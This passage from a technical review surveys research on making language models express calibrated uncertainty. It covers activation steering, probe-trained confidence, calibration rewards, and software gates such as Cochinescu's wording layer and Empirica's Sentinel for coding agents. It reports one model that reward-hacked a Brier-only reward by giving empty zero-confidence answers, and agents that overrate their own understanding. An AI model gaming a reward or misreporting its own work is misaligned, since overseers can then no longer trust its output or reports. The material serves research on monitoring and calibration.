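One can treat a model's activations at one layer as a point in space. Ji and colleagues collected questions that the model answered with very high verbal uncertainty and others that it answered with very low verbal uncertainty. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question within each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the verbal uncertainty direction:

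r = (mean for uncertain answers − mean for certain answers) / length of that difference

Adding a multiple of the direction r to the activations made the models' answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The direction extracted from TriviaQA also worked on the other two collections. Because a language model had both chosen the examples and judged the results, the researchers extracted a second direction by measuring how similar answers were to stock phrases such as "I simply don't know". The second direction had the same effect.

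But the two groups contain different questions, so the direction may reflect question difficulty as well as doubtful wording. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) holds difficulty and topic constant by computing the steering direction from answers to the same question that differ in expressed confidence.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) supports the idea of a linear dimension, but its results suggest that the same intervention doesn't always add the same amount of doubt. Boosting 20 uncertainty features in the small model Qwen3-4B made its wording more doubtful on both probable and improbable items. On improbable items, the effect grew with the boost. On probable ones, it moved some answers from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain" but no further, even at five times the strength. A system that scales its intervention to the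 size of the gap therefore can't count on a proportional change in wording.

### Detecting wrong answers

Before any steering, Ji and colleagues tested whether the two uncertainties could identify wrong answers. They fed both into a logistic regression, a simple formula that weights its inputs and returns a probability. The table gives the AUROC for each uncertainty alone and for the two combined.

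| Questions | Model | Semantic | Verbal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-8B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | Qwen | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-8B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| | Mistral | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| | Qwen | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| PopQA | Llama-8B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| | Mistral | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| | Qwen | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

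The combination beats semantic uncertainty alone in all nine rows, by an average of 5.5 AUROC points (on a scale to 100). The average gain over the better of the two single signals is only 1.8 points. The largest such gain is on PopQA with Llama, where AUROC rises from 71.2 to 75.7. Verbal uncertainty alone does as well as the combination for Qwen on the same questions.

That last result is probably because this test counts refusals as not wrong. Qwen refused 37% of the PopQA questions, so a signal that predicts refusals classifies many cases correctly without indicating whether the answers the model does give are true.

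The paper concludes that the mismatch between the two uncertainties predicts errors better than semantic uncertainty alone. But the regression takes the two values as separate inputs and can give them any weights, so its success doesn't show that their *difference* is the useful quantity.

Ji and colleagues also trained probes to predict both uncertainties from the activations at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer, to avoid drawing ten samples per question. With Llama, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.74 on TriviaQA and from 0.66 to 0.57 on NQ-Open, but hardly changed on PopQA.

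### Steering by the size of the gap

When the detector flags an answer as probably wrong, the software generates it again with the verbal uncertainty direction added to the activations. The strength of the push is

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, cut off below at 0 and above at a maximum

The lower limit makes the correction one-sided, like the signed gap rule, so it leaves an answer that already sounds too doubtful unchanged. The upper limit has to suit the model, and the researchers set it to 1.0 for the small Llama and 0.4 for Mistral.

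These are the average results over the three collections, as shares of all questions. A wrong answer counts as confident if its verbal uncertainty is below a threshold. Hedged wrong answers were rare before steering, so the table gives only their share afterwards.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers, after | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
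| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Ji and colleagues present the method as an alternative to abstaining, because it is meant to express degrees of doubt in the answer. For the small Llama and Mistral, about two thirds of the net drop in confident wrong answers came from refusals, and only a third from hedging. Qwen and the larger Llama hedged more than they refused.

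The trade still looks worthwhile for the small Llama under the gate's earlier penalties: 10 for an unhedged wrong claim, 3 for a hedged wrong one, 2 for declining to answer, and 1 for hedging a true claim. If the model hedged none of its original answers, steering reduces the total penalty per 100 questions from 362 to 289. Even if steering had added a hedge to every remaining correct answer, the total would be 335.

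Ji and colleagues tested how much of this effect comes from the direction itself by pushing the small Llama's activations in random directions, with the same strength, whenever the detector fired. On TriviaQA, the random pushes cut confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the real direction cut them to 19.0%, so most of the benefit came from disturbing a doubtful answer in any way. On NQ-Open, the random pushes cut them from 40.2% to 35.2% and the real direction to 26.2%, so the direction clearly mattered more there.

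Replacing the ten samples with probes also weakened the correction. On TriviaQA, the rate of confident wrong answers was 22.3%, only one percentage point below that of the unsteered model. On PopQA, the average verbal uncertainty of correct answers rose from 0.17 to 0.39 with probes, but only to 0.20 with samples.

### Where steering goes wrong

In one example, the unsteered model correctly answers that the third river around Manhattan, besides the Hudson and the East, is the Harlem River. At a steering strength of 0.70, it says it is not certain but still names the Harlem. Raising the strength to 1.4 makes it say it can't verify the name, so the user no longer gets the answer.

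In another example, the measurement was faulty. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the model correctly named Auroras Encore in every sample shown. But the samples added different jockeys and finishing times, so the software counted them as different meanings and computed a high entropy of 1.83 out of a possible 2.30. After steering, the model declined to name the winner and said it had no access to real-time data, which a question about a 2013 race doesn't require. The measurement had applied doubt about the details to the whole answer. A system that scored each claim separately would have had a better chance of keeping the correct winner.

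The opposite failure occurs when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. It read "a third divided by a half" as 3 divided by 0.5 and kept answering 6, so the entropy was zero. The gap was also zero, so the method applied no push. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only short answers, and that making a model sound less sure doesn't correct its errors.

### Training a model to state its probe's score

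Steering requires access to the activations every time the model answers, which most users of commercial models don't have. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, use the activations only during training. Their method is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and for confidence stated as a number from 1 to 100.

There are reasons not to start from the confidence a model reports. According to Xi and colleagues' summary, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that this number predicts whether a model will submit an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Rescaling the number can correct its average level but can't add information about which answers are wrong.

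The researchers used Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered TriviaQA training questions 20 times, and a probe read the activations just before each answer to estimate the chance that it was right. Software then replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's estimate, both after the answer and wherever the chain of thought mentioned it. A second language model, Gemma-4-31B, rejected responses whose wording clashed with the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model (the version before instruction training) on 10,000 of the edited responses, so the finished model needs no probe.

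The editing changes only the stated confidence, even when the answer is wrong. In one response, the model names York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence, when the right answer is Glasgow. The probe gives 66%, so the edited training example keeps York and lowers the confidence to match. This example is still badly overconfident, but the method only needs the confidence figures to be right on average.

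This table gives calibration errors for Qwen3-14B, in points. The second column averages three other collections of factual questions that the training never used.

| Where the stated confidence comes from | TriviaQA | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.8 | 54.2 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 1.3 | 27.4 |
| Training on measured accuracy | 9.3 | 22.7 |
| ConfTuner | 4.8 | 12.5 |
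| Training on probe scores | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Training on each question's average probe score | 1.2 | 9.9 |

Rescaling works almost perfectly on the questions used to fit it but fails on other questions. Training on probe scores also improves discrimination on those other questions, raising AUROC from 0.72 to 0.78. The error for Ministral-3-8B fell similarly, from 63.4 points to 14.0, or to 8.9 with question averages. When Xi and colleagues ran the same training with the original confidence numbers, the error for Qwen stayed at 52.2, so the new numbers caused the improvement.

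ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final number, discriminates better on the other questions, with an AUROC of 0.82. But about a fifth of its responses also state a confidence in the chain of thought, and in 28% of those the two numbers differ by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for the probe-trained model. A gate that reads stated confidence from a ConfTuner response would need a rule for which number to use.

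Measured accuracy makes a worse label than the probe, which is surprising because it is closer to the truth. With ten samples, it misses a question's true accuracy by about 8 points, against 19 for the probe. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's ranking because the activations already contain the information behind it. Some of the variation in measured accuracy isn't in the activations, so the model can only memorise it question by question. The main evidence comes from an experiment with mixed labels. Labels that combined the probe's ranking with the spread of the accuracy labels recovered about 70% of the improvement on other questions, while labels that combined the accuracy ranking with the probe's spread recovered none. They say that this is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

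The method shares the probe's weaknesses. In one test, the options in multiple-choice questions were rotated to find questions where the model chose the same wrong option every time. The original Qwen's stated confidence on these questions was 89%, and the retrained model's was still 69%, with an accuracy of about 6%. The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. It is much weaker at picking out the right answer from several answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65.

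The probe's calibration also depends on the subject. On a set of mathematics problems, the TriviaQA probe still ranked answers well (AUROC 0.86), but its calibration error was 40 points. Xi and colleagues therefore claim calibration only for knowledge questions with short, checkable answers.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence without any internal signal. The standard method for reasoning models lets the model attempt a question, checks the answer, and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty:

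reward = y − (q − y)²

Here q is the confidence the model states and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is always highest when the model reports honestly, with q = p, as with the Brier loss for graded wording. The first term grows with p, so finding a better answer also raises the reward. For a bridge answer with a 40% chance of being correct, the average reward is −0.16 if the model states 97% and +0.16 if it states 40%. The standard reward averages 0.40 in both cases.

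The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with an honest 40% confidence scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately useless answer with zero confidence scores 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never accurate. A logarithmic penalty can have the same effect even with the correctness term, because it grows without limit. In a small guessing game, the model trained with it nearly always gave an invalid answer. That didn't happen on real questions, though accuracy was slightly lower than with the Brier penalty.

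For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They also stopped dividing by the spread of rewards, a step that He and colleagues later blamed for a model's failure to follow confidence targets.

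On HotpotQA, models trained with the standard reward and with RLCR had nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%), but their calibration errors were 37 and 3 points. On six other datasets, the error was 40 points for the untrained model, 46 with the standard reward and 21 with RLCR. So standard training made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, while RLCR improved it but did not make it good. On those six datasets, stated confidence under the standard reward was no better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.50), compared with an AUROC of 0.68 under RLCR.

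Part of the improvement comes from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA error rises from 3 points to 9, but responses shrink from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the same analysis to the standard model lowers its error only from 37 points to 34, so the reward matters far more than the prompt.

Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention, giving the model 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. This reward again sets a Chow-style threshold. When they then asked the model to state its confidence as a number, its calibration error was 31 points, because it had only learned whether its chance of being right was above or below one half. That might be enough for a gate that uses the same wording for every hedge, but not for one that varies the wording with the model's confidence.

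RLCR may be sensitive to the starting model and the details of training. With Qwen3-8B, the HotpotQA error fell only from 36 points to 23. Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B for up to 437 steps, and the average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They tuned those runs only lightly, so the failure shows little about the method's limits. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning, and aims to improve calibration with little loss of accuracy.

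A model's wording can be overconfident even when its confidence score is calibrated. For example, it can write that a bridge "opened in 1931" and put a confidence of 40 in a separate field that the user never sees. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains the wording itself. It assigns a phrase to each band of confidence and has a second model add the phrase to the training answers without changing what they assert. For confidence above 0.3 and up to 0.4, the phrase is "somewhat doubtful", so the bridge answer would become something like "it is somewhat doubtful that it opened in 1931".

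### Steering, training or blocking

These methods put the work in different places, and so they fail in different ways.

| Method | Needs at run time | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Access to activations, plus ten samples and a judge model, or probes | Right answers can turn into refusals |
| Training on probe scores | Only the retrained model | Confidence can be wrong on unfamiliar subjects |
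| RLCR | The retrained model, and more tokens if it writes an analysis | A badly designed reward can destroy accuracy |
| Gate | A reading of stated confidence and an estimate of actual confidence | A noisy estimate can block good claims and pass bad ones |

Training requires the least extra computation once it is done, but somebody has to repeat it for every new model, with access to its weights. It can also have side effects that have little to do with confidence. In one version of RLCR trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 written analyses. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that step, because the model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

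A gate can work with a closed model because it can estimate actual confidence from repeated samples or a past record. It is also the only one of these methods that can guarantee an unhedged claim is blocked when estimated confidence is low. Steering and training only make such claims less likely. A gate can still let an overconfident claim through if its confidence estimate is too high.

The methods can also be combined: a retrained model could provide the gate's estimate of actual confidence in a single response, whereas sampling might take dozens. On unfamiliar questions, though, the best calibration error Xi and colleagues report for Qwen is about 10 points, roughly equal to the entire 0.10 tolerance in the earlier examples.

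If the gate takes both numbers from the retrained model, it will have nothing to react to when the model's estimate is badly wrong, because a model that has learned to state its estimate will still show a gap near zero. This applies to the multiple-choice questions that the model always got wrong with 69% confidence. To catch such claims, the gate needs an estimate that doesn't come from the model's own statement, such as the model's past accuracy on similar questions or a check against a source.

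## A software layer that decides how firmly each claim is put

A gate can also set the wording instead of leaving it to the model. Sebastian Cochinescu's *Truth for Believable AI* describes a software layer around an unmodified language model. The layer gives every claim a confidence and a source label, then uses a fixed table to look up how firmly to state it. The model supplies the fact, and the layer adds "I believe" or declines to answer.

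Cochinescu (2026) built the layer because, he argues in *Perceived AGI*, a chatbot seems more like a mind when it voices doubt and admits mistakes. He treats that habit as separate from statistical calibration, but he still tested whether the doubt the layer expressed matched the evidence, because an agent can also sound humble by hedging everything.

### From confidence and source to wording

The layer stores each claim as a subject, an attribute and a value, such as a bridge, its opening year and 1931. It then estimates confidence from the average probability of the answer's tokens and, separately, from sampling consistency, the share of eight further samples that match the answer.

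The claim's combined confidence is the lower of the two estimates. If the tokens of "1931" have an average probability of 0.90 but only four of the eight samples repeat the year, the combined confidence is 0.50. Cochinescu chose the minimum so that one inflated estimate isn't enough for the agent to state a claim firmly. He accepted that one noisy estimate can then make the agent hedge unnecessarily.

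The source label records whether the software got the claim from the model's memory, a document, an inference from another fact, or the user. The software already has this information, so it doesn't need a classifier to infer the source. The label and the combined confidence together determine the wording.

| Source | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | Decline | Heavy hedge | Assert |
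| Retrieved document | Heavy hedge | Light hedge | Assert |
| Inferred from another fact | Decline | Heavy hedge | Light hedge |
| Told by the user | Heavy hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |

A separate rule declines any claim with confidence below 0.15. For scoring, Cochinescu assigned a stated confidence of 0.3 to a heavy hedge, 0.6 to a light hedge and 0.9 to a plain assertion. He chose these values in advance and did not measure how listeners understood the phrases.

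The layer stores actual confidence and caps stated confidence by rule, but it never computes or stores the third part of the state, the gap between them. The gap can be worked out from the table. A plain assertion has s = 0.9 and requires p ≥ 0.75, so its gap is at most 0.15. The largest gap for any wording is 0.20, for a light hedge at p = 0.40. The rules don't limit underclaiming in this way, and an inferred claim with p = 0.95 still gets a light hedge, which gives a gap of −0.35.

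Mielke and colleagues built the closest forerunner, a chatbot system that also had three settings for tone: admitting ignorance, expressing doubt and sounding confident. They searched for the cut-offs that made confident answers right most often, and with those cut-offs the system never chose to admit ignorance. It handled single questions, with no source labels and no memory of earlier answers.

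### Corrections and the log

Cochinescu's layer keeps its claims between sessions, so it needs a rule for when users dispute them. It accepts a correction if the stored claim has a confidence below 0.75 or if a document in its retrieval store supports the correction. Otherwise it keeps the claim and logs the refusal. If it has no stored claim on the subject, it accepts the user's claim. The layer can output "I was wrong" only when the log contains a matching accepted change.

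Cochinescu illustrates the rules with a five-turn exchange, which could be adapted to the bridge as follows. The user asks when the bridge opened, and the model answers 1931 from memory with a combined confidence of 0.90, so the layer asserts 1931 and stores it. The user then objects that it opened in 1936. No document supports that year and the stored confidence is above 0.75, so the layer keeps 1931 and logs the refusal to change it.

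In the third turn the user says 1934, and this time a document gives the same year. The layer admits its mistake, stores 1934 with the user as its source, and logs the change. When the user repeats the question, the layer answers 1934, and the scoring doesn't count this as a contradiction because the change is in the log. The software finds no candidate answer to the fifth question, so the layer declines to answer.

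The layer stated the wrong year as plain fact, but in the fourth turn it can only hedge the right one, even though a document supports it. This is because the table never allows a plain assertion of something the user said.

Accepted corrections also enter the store with a fixed confidence of 0.85. Cochinescu acknowledges that a hostile user can rewrite any weakly held claim, even when a document contradicts the correction. The fixed confidence makes this worse because it is above the threshold of 0.75, so once a user has replaced a true but weakly held claim with a false one, a later user can correct it only if a document supports the correction.

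### The test on 60 countries

After the layer passed all five checks on a synthetic model, Cochinescu tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model with half a billion parameters. The test used the capitals of 60 countries, and the software inferred each country's continent from its capital. Without the layer, the model got 45 capitals right. It gave something like a refusal only once, and it gave one country's former capital as its answer with an average token probability of 0.94.

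The software generated 120 conversations of 24 turns each, spread over three sessions. They contained questions, repeated questions, statements and corrections. Half of the statements and corrections were false. The retrieval store covered 34 of the countries and had outdated information about one of them.

Cochinescu compared seven configurations. The first was the full layer, the second always asserted its claims, and the third always hedged them. The fourth and fifth chose the wording based only on confidence, but the fourth kept the separate rule for declining and the fifth dropped it. The sixth revised its claims without flagging the changes, and the seventh had no store.

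The published rates for coverage, accuracy and confident falsehoods give the following results per 100 questions.

| Outcome | Always assert | Full layer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 83.8 | 77.0 |
| Wrong answer, put as plain fact | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Wrong answer, hedged | 0 | 4.5 |
| No answer | 7.5 | 16.7 |

Confident falsehoods fell from 8.7% to 1.8% of questions, while coverage fell from 92.5% to 83.3%. About two thirds of the drop in confident falsehoods came from hedging wrong answers and one third from giving fewer of them. With activation steering on the small Llama, about one third came from hedging and two thirds from giving fewer wrong answers. The software layer also reduced right answers by nearly seven per 100 questions, or almost three for every wrong answer avoided.

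The correction rule accepted 87.5% of true corrections and 42.0% of false ones, which passed Cochinescu's test. Most accepted corrections concerned facts that the layer had not yet stored, and for such facts it accepts every correction. When a correction contradicted a stored claim, the layer accepted 12 of 27 true ones (44%) and 19 of 131 false ones (15%). These rates depend heavily on the retrieval store, since a true correction to a firmly held claim succeeds only if the store contains the right document.

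All 42 changes that the layer flagged as acknowledged had a matching log entry, as the rule guarantees unless the code has a bug. In 31 of these cases, the user saw an admission in the form "I was wrong about X—I said u, it is v". In ten of those 31, "I said" was false because the layer had stored the old value but had not told it to the user earlier in the conversation.

### When always asserting looks well calibrated

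Cochinescu set pass marks for these tests in advance, though nobody else can confirm the order because the protocol and the first results entered the project's repository together. The main pass mark was for calibration error, calculated from the assigned values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The full layer's error had to be at least 2 points lower than that of both always asserting and always hedging. It failed badly, with an error of 25 to 27 points, compared with at most 3.5 for always asserting.

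Always asserting did so well by coincidence, because about 90% of its answers were right and a plain assertion was assigned a value of 0.9. It behaved like the constant agent in the earlier table. On harder questions, with 60% of answers right, its calibration error would have been 30 points.

But the full layer did underclaim, as its accuracy for each wording shows, so its error was not just an artefact of the metric. In this table, Cochinescu used only one of the two confidence estimates at a time.

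| Wording | Assigned stated confidence | Accuracy, using sampling consistency | Accuracy, using token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy hedge | 30% | 77% | 77% |
| Light hedge | 60% | 97% | 96% |
| Plain assertion | 90% | 95% | 80% |

With the two estimates combined, the layer lightly hedged 660 answers, and 96.8% of them were right. Of the 660, 609 were inferences and 51 came from the user. An inferred claim gets a light hedge under the table only when its confidence is at least 0.75, so the layer's estimate supported firmer wording for all 609. Cochinescu had noticed before the test that capping how firmly these claims are worded would conflict with the calibration check, but he kept both the cap and the check.

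Under the penalties used earlier for the gate, always asserting incurs 102 penalty units per 100 questions. The full layer incurs 65 for wrong answers and refusals. Light hedges on true claims add about 34, because 660 of its 1,869 responses to questions had one. Heavy hedges on true claims probably add another 11, if heavily hedged claims were right 77% of the time, as in the table. By this measure the layer does slightly worse than always asserting, with a total of about 110. If the penalty for a wrong plain claim rises from 10 to 20, the layer does better, with about 128 units compared with 189 for always asserting.

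A designer could reduce the underclaiming by fitting the wording to data instead of fixing it in advance. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, using a different layer that also leaves the model unchanged. They asked language models to rate how confident various hedged statements sounded, and stored each hedging phrase with its range of ratings.

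When the model answers a question, their system estimates a confidence μ and corrects it with a formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong:

μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b)

Here logit(μ) is the logarithm of μ/(1 − μ), and σ turns the result back into a probability. Fitting sets w and b. The system then looks up the phrases whose ratings are closest to μ′, and another model rewrites the answer using them. If answers at 60% confidence are right 97% of the time, the fitted formula moves them towards firmer phrases.

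In tests on five open models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used for fitting. But like other rescaling, the formula can't correct a poor ranking of the answers as long as w is positive.

### Two signals that disagree

After the calibration check failed, Cochinescu added a discrimination test that measures the AUROC of the layer's wording, excluding refusals. A configuration that always asserts scores exactly 0.5, so it can't pass by coincidence.

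The layer scored 0.66 when sampling consistency was its only confidence estimate. It scored 0.41 with token probability instead, so wrong answers tended to get firmer wording than right ones. Fluent errors, such as naming the former capital, had high token probabilities, so the layer asserted them. Meanwhile, the source rules allowed only hedged wording for inferred and user-supplied claims, although nearly all of those claims were right.

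When Cochinescu chose the wording from token probability alone, without source labels, the AUROC was 0.57, so token probability was weakly informative rather than misleading. The low score came from combining this weak signal with a table that held back the most accurate claims. Taking the lower of the token probability and consistency estimates gave an AUROC of 0.65, about the same as consistency alone. Token probability was the lower estimate for 18 of the 60 facts.

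Whether these scores differ from chance (0.5) depends on whether the conversations or the facts are treated as independent. If the 120 conversations are independent, the 95% interval is 0.37 to 0.45 for token probability and 0.60 to 0.73 for consistency, so both scores differ from chance. But every conversation draws on the same 60 facts, and the software reuses the model's stored answers, so a capital that the model gets wrong is wrong every time the model answers from memory. When Cochinescu treated the facts as the independent units, the intervals widened to 0.30 to 0.57 and 0.45 to 0.89, both of which include chance.

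He then ran the layer with consistency alone, and it passed his discrimination test, but he had chosen this configuration because he already knew its score. A new set of conversations using the same 60 facts gave a similar AUROC of 0.68. This rules out a lucky choice of conversations, but not a lucky choice of facts.

A confidence gate that does well in a small test can fail on new prompts. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) trained a probe, intended as a confidence gate, on 100 cookery answers from the small model Gemma 4 E2B. The probe's AUROC was 0.68 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, but fell to 0.52 on 193 new prompts. The model's wording was not a useful cue either, since it sounded sure in 91% of its answers whether they were right or wrong.

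### What the source labels added

In Cochinescu's test, a plain confidence threshold separated right answers from wrong ones better than the full layer did, with an AUROC of 0.715 against 0.653. The intervals overlap even when the conversations are treated as independent, so this isn't a firm result. The comparison may also favour the threshold, because it hedges weak answers that the full layer declines to give, and declined answers aren't scored. Still, the test provided no evidence that source labels helped the layer tell right answers from wrong ones.

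The labels may have prevented a few confident falsehoods. The layer stated falsehoods as plain fact in 3.1% of cases without the labels and 1.8% with them. The difference of 1.2 points was smaller than the 2 points Cochinescu had required. Always asserting had a rate of 8.7%, so most of the improvement over it came from the confidence estimates.

This was a weak test of source labels, because only one document in the store was out of date. The labels are also crude, since they record how a claim arrived but not the quality of its source. Every retrieved claim had a fixed confidence of 0.80, so the layer asserted them all and would have treated an anonymous forum post the same as an official record.

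### Limits based on the quality of a source

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice that several sources all depend on one weak source. In one example, several web pages say that the fictional town of Veramoor was founded in 1204, but all of them trace back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Cochinescu's layer would label the claim as retrieved and assert it.

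Twelve models each answered 100 questions of this kind. Seven presented the weak claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%. The same five accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims backed by independent records, so general caution alone doesn't explain their low rates.

Some models identified weak sourcing when asked about it but did not take it into account in their answers. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sourcing, it identified the problem in 97 of 100 cases. When it answered from its own written summary of the pages, it described 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching its own verdict on the sourcing to the summary as a separate label reduced that number to 3.

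When Claude Opus supplied correct verdicts, four cheaper OpenAI models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. This is much stronger evidence for source labels than Cochinescu's test, but it concerns labels that give a verdict on the evidence. The models also followed wrong verdicts. In runs that included a deliberately poor labeller, they presented as established 159 of the 164 weak claims that were wrongly labelled and none of the 236 that were correctly labelled.

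Software can work out part of such a verdict by tracing each record to its origins. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose a gate that counts two records as independent only if they share no origin. The gate covers what an agent says about itself or its user, such as "You asked me to share this information publicly" when the supposed request came from an untrusted document. It also blocks claims that have expired, that a newer record has replaced, or that the listener has no right to see.

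He and Yu wrote 24 test cases, 19 of which contained claims that the agent should not state plainly. A simple rule based on source tags let 18 of the 19 through, while the full gate let none through and passed all five legitimate claims. But He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases, and the tests used no language model. The result shows that the code follows its rules, but not how well software could extract claims and their origins from ordinary text.

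An agent's memory also has to preserve where a claim came from and how uncertain it was. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that condense conversations into facts for an agent to use later. In the test sessions, someone mentions that Alice has become an administrator. She later loses that role, but the sessions don't include the change. Both products stored her promotion as an unqualified fact. An agent controlling access then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the session included the correction, it granted none.

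The agents responded mainly to how confident the stored sentence sounded. Five models wrongly granted 81% of requests after reading "Alice's clearance is admin", but at most 40% after "Alice is *probably* an admin". Adding that a user had said so made little difference for four of the five. Labeling the information as unverified also had little or no effect on some models. The labels in LaunderBench may have worked better because they gave a definite verdict on the source. Cochinescu's layer avoids the problem in its answers by having software, not the model, turn the label into wording.

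Kwon's most effective remedy was a second source. Three models made no wrong grants when they could check the memory against a reliable staff directory. Cochinescu's rule of looking for a supporting document is similar, but it applies only to firmly held claims. The layer also loses the user's doubt when it stores a correction. It would store both "I think it may have been 1934" and "It was 1934" with a confidence of 0.85.

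## Agent software that checks self-assessment against test results

A coding agent can run the code it writes, so it can get better evidence about its work than a chatbot answering trivia questions can. If the agent reports that it has fixed a login bug, a test suite can show within minutes whether logins work. Empirica, an open-source program by David Van Assche, uses such evidence to measure how far an agent overrates its own understanding. It is designed mainly for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

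Empirica stores the agent's rating of itself, an estimate based on evidence, and the difference between the two. The ratings describe how well the agent understands a task rather than the probability that a claim is true. Empirica's gate blocks file edits rather than unhedged claims, and it uses the agent's own rating because the evidence doesn't exist yet when the agent asks to edit.

### One cycle of work

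Empirica divides work into cycles, each covering one or two goals. Each cycle starts with a step called PREFLIGHT, in which the agent rates itself from 0 to 1 on 13 scales, including *know* (its grasp of the subject), *uncertainty* and *change* (how much it has altered). Van Assche's *Adding Epistemic Hooks to Your Workflow* describes an agent working on a login bug. The agent has read the bug report but not the code, so it rates *know* at 0.40 and *uncertainty* at 0.50.

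Next, the agent investigates and logs its findings, open questions and dead ends. Claude Code runs Empirica's gate, the Sentinel, before every tool call. The Sentinel always allows reading and searching, but it blocks edits and commands that change files until the agent passes a step called CHECK.

At CHECK the agent rates itself again. In version 1.6.0, Empirica required *know* to be at least 0.70 and *uncertainty* at most 0.35 before the agent could start editing. Otherwise, it had to keep investigating. The agent in the example reports 0.80 and 0.15, so it can start editing.

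After the edits, in POSTFLIGHT, the agent rates itself a third time and the software compares these ratings with evidence. The evidence includes test results, the number of findings the agent logged, the change log kept by the version-control program Git, and warnings from linters, which look for suspicious code without running it.

Since version 1.8.0, Empirica's limit on *uncertainty* has depended on the stakes, so it is stricter for high-risk security work than for routine work. The reasoning is the same as for raising the confidence floor when errors do more harm. Other details may have changed since these descriptions were written. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists 40 releases between 22 March and 6 May, and Empirica had reached version 1.11.9 by early June.

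### The measured gap

Van Assche, in *Grounded Calibration vs Self-Assessment*, gives this example of a POSTFLIGHT comparison.

| Scale | Agent's rating | Estimate from evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Know* | 0.85 | 0.62 | +0.23 |
| *Uncertainty* | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

Both differences are overclaims, even though their signs are opposite, because the agent reported more knowledge and less doubt than the evidence supported. It also underrated how much it had changed, by 0.40, and how coherent its code was, by 0.20. The overall calibration score was 0.14, where 0 is perfect. This is smaller than any of the four differences, presumably because the score averages in scales with smaller gaps. A gate that used the overall score could therefore miss a large overclaim about knowledge.

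Van Assche describes these numbers as real output from a session. His tutorial gives the same overall score and the same differences for *know* and *uncertainty*, but 0.20 instead of 0.40 for *change*. The example is therefore better treated as an illustration of the format than as a record of one session.

Evidence covered 69% of the ratings in this example, which is consistent with nine of the 13 scales. If coverage is below 30%, Empirica labels the evidence insufficient and keeps the agent's ratings, marked as unverified. This is better than calculating a gap from very little evidence. But the rule depends only on the share of scales covered, so evidence on four of the 13 is enough, even if *know* isn't one of them.

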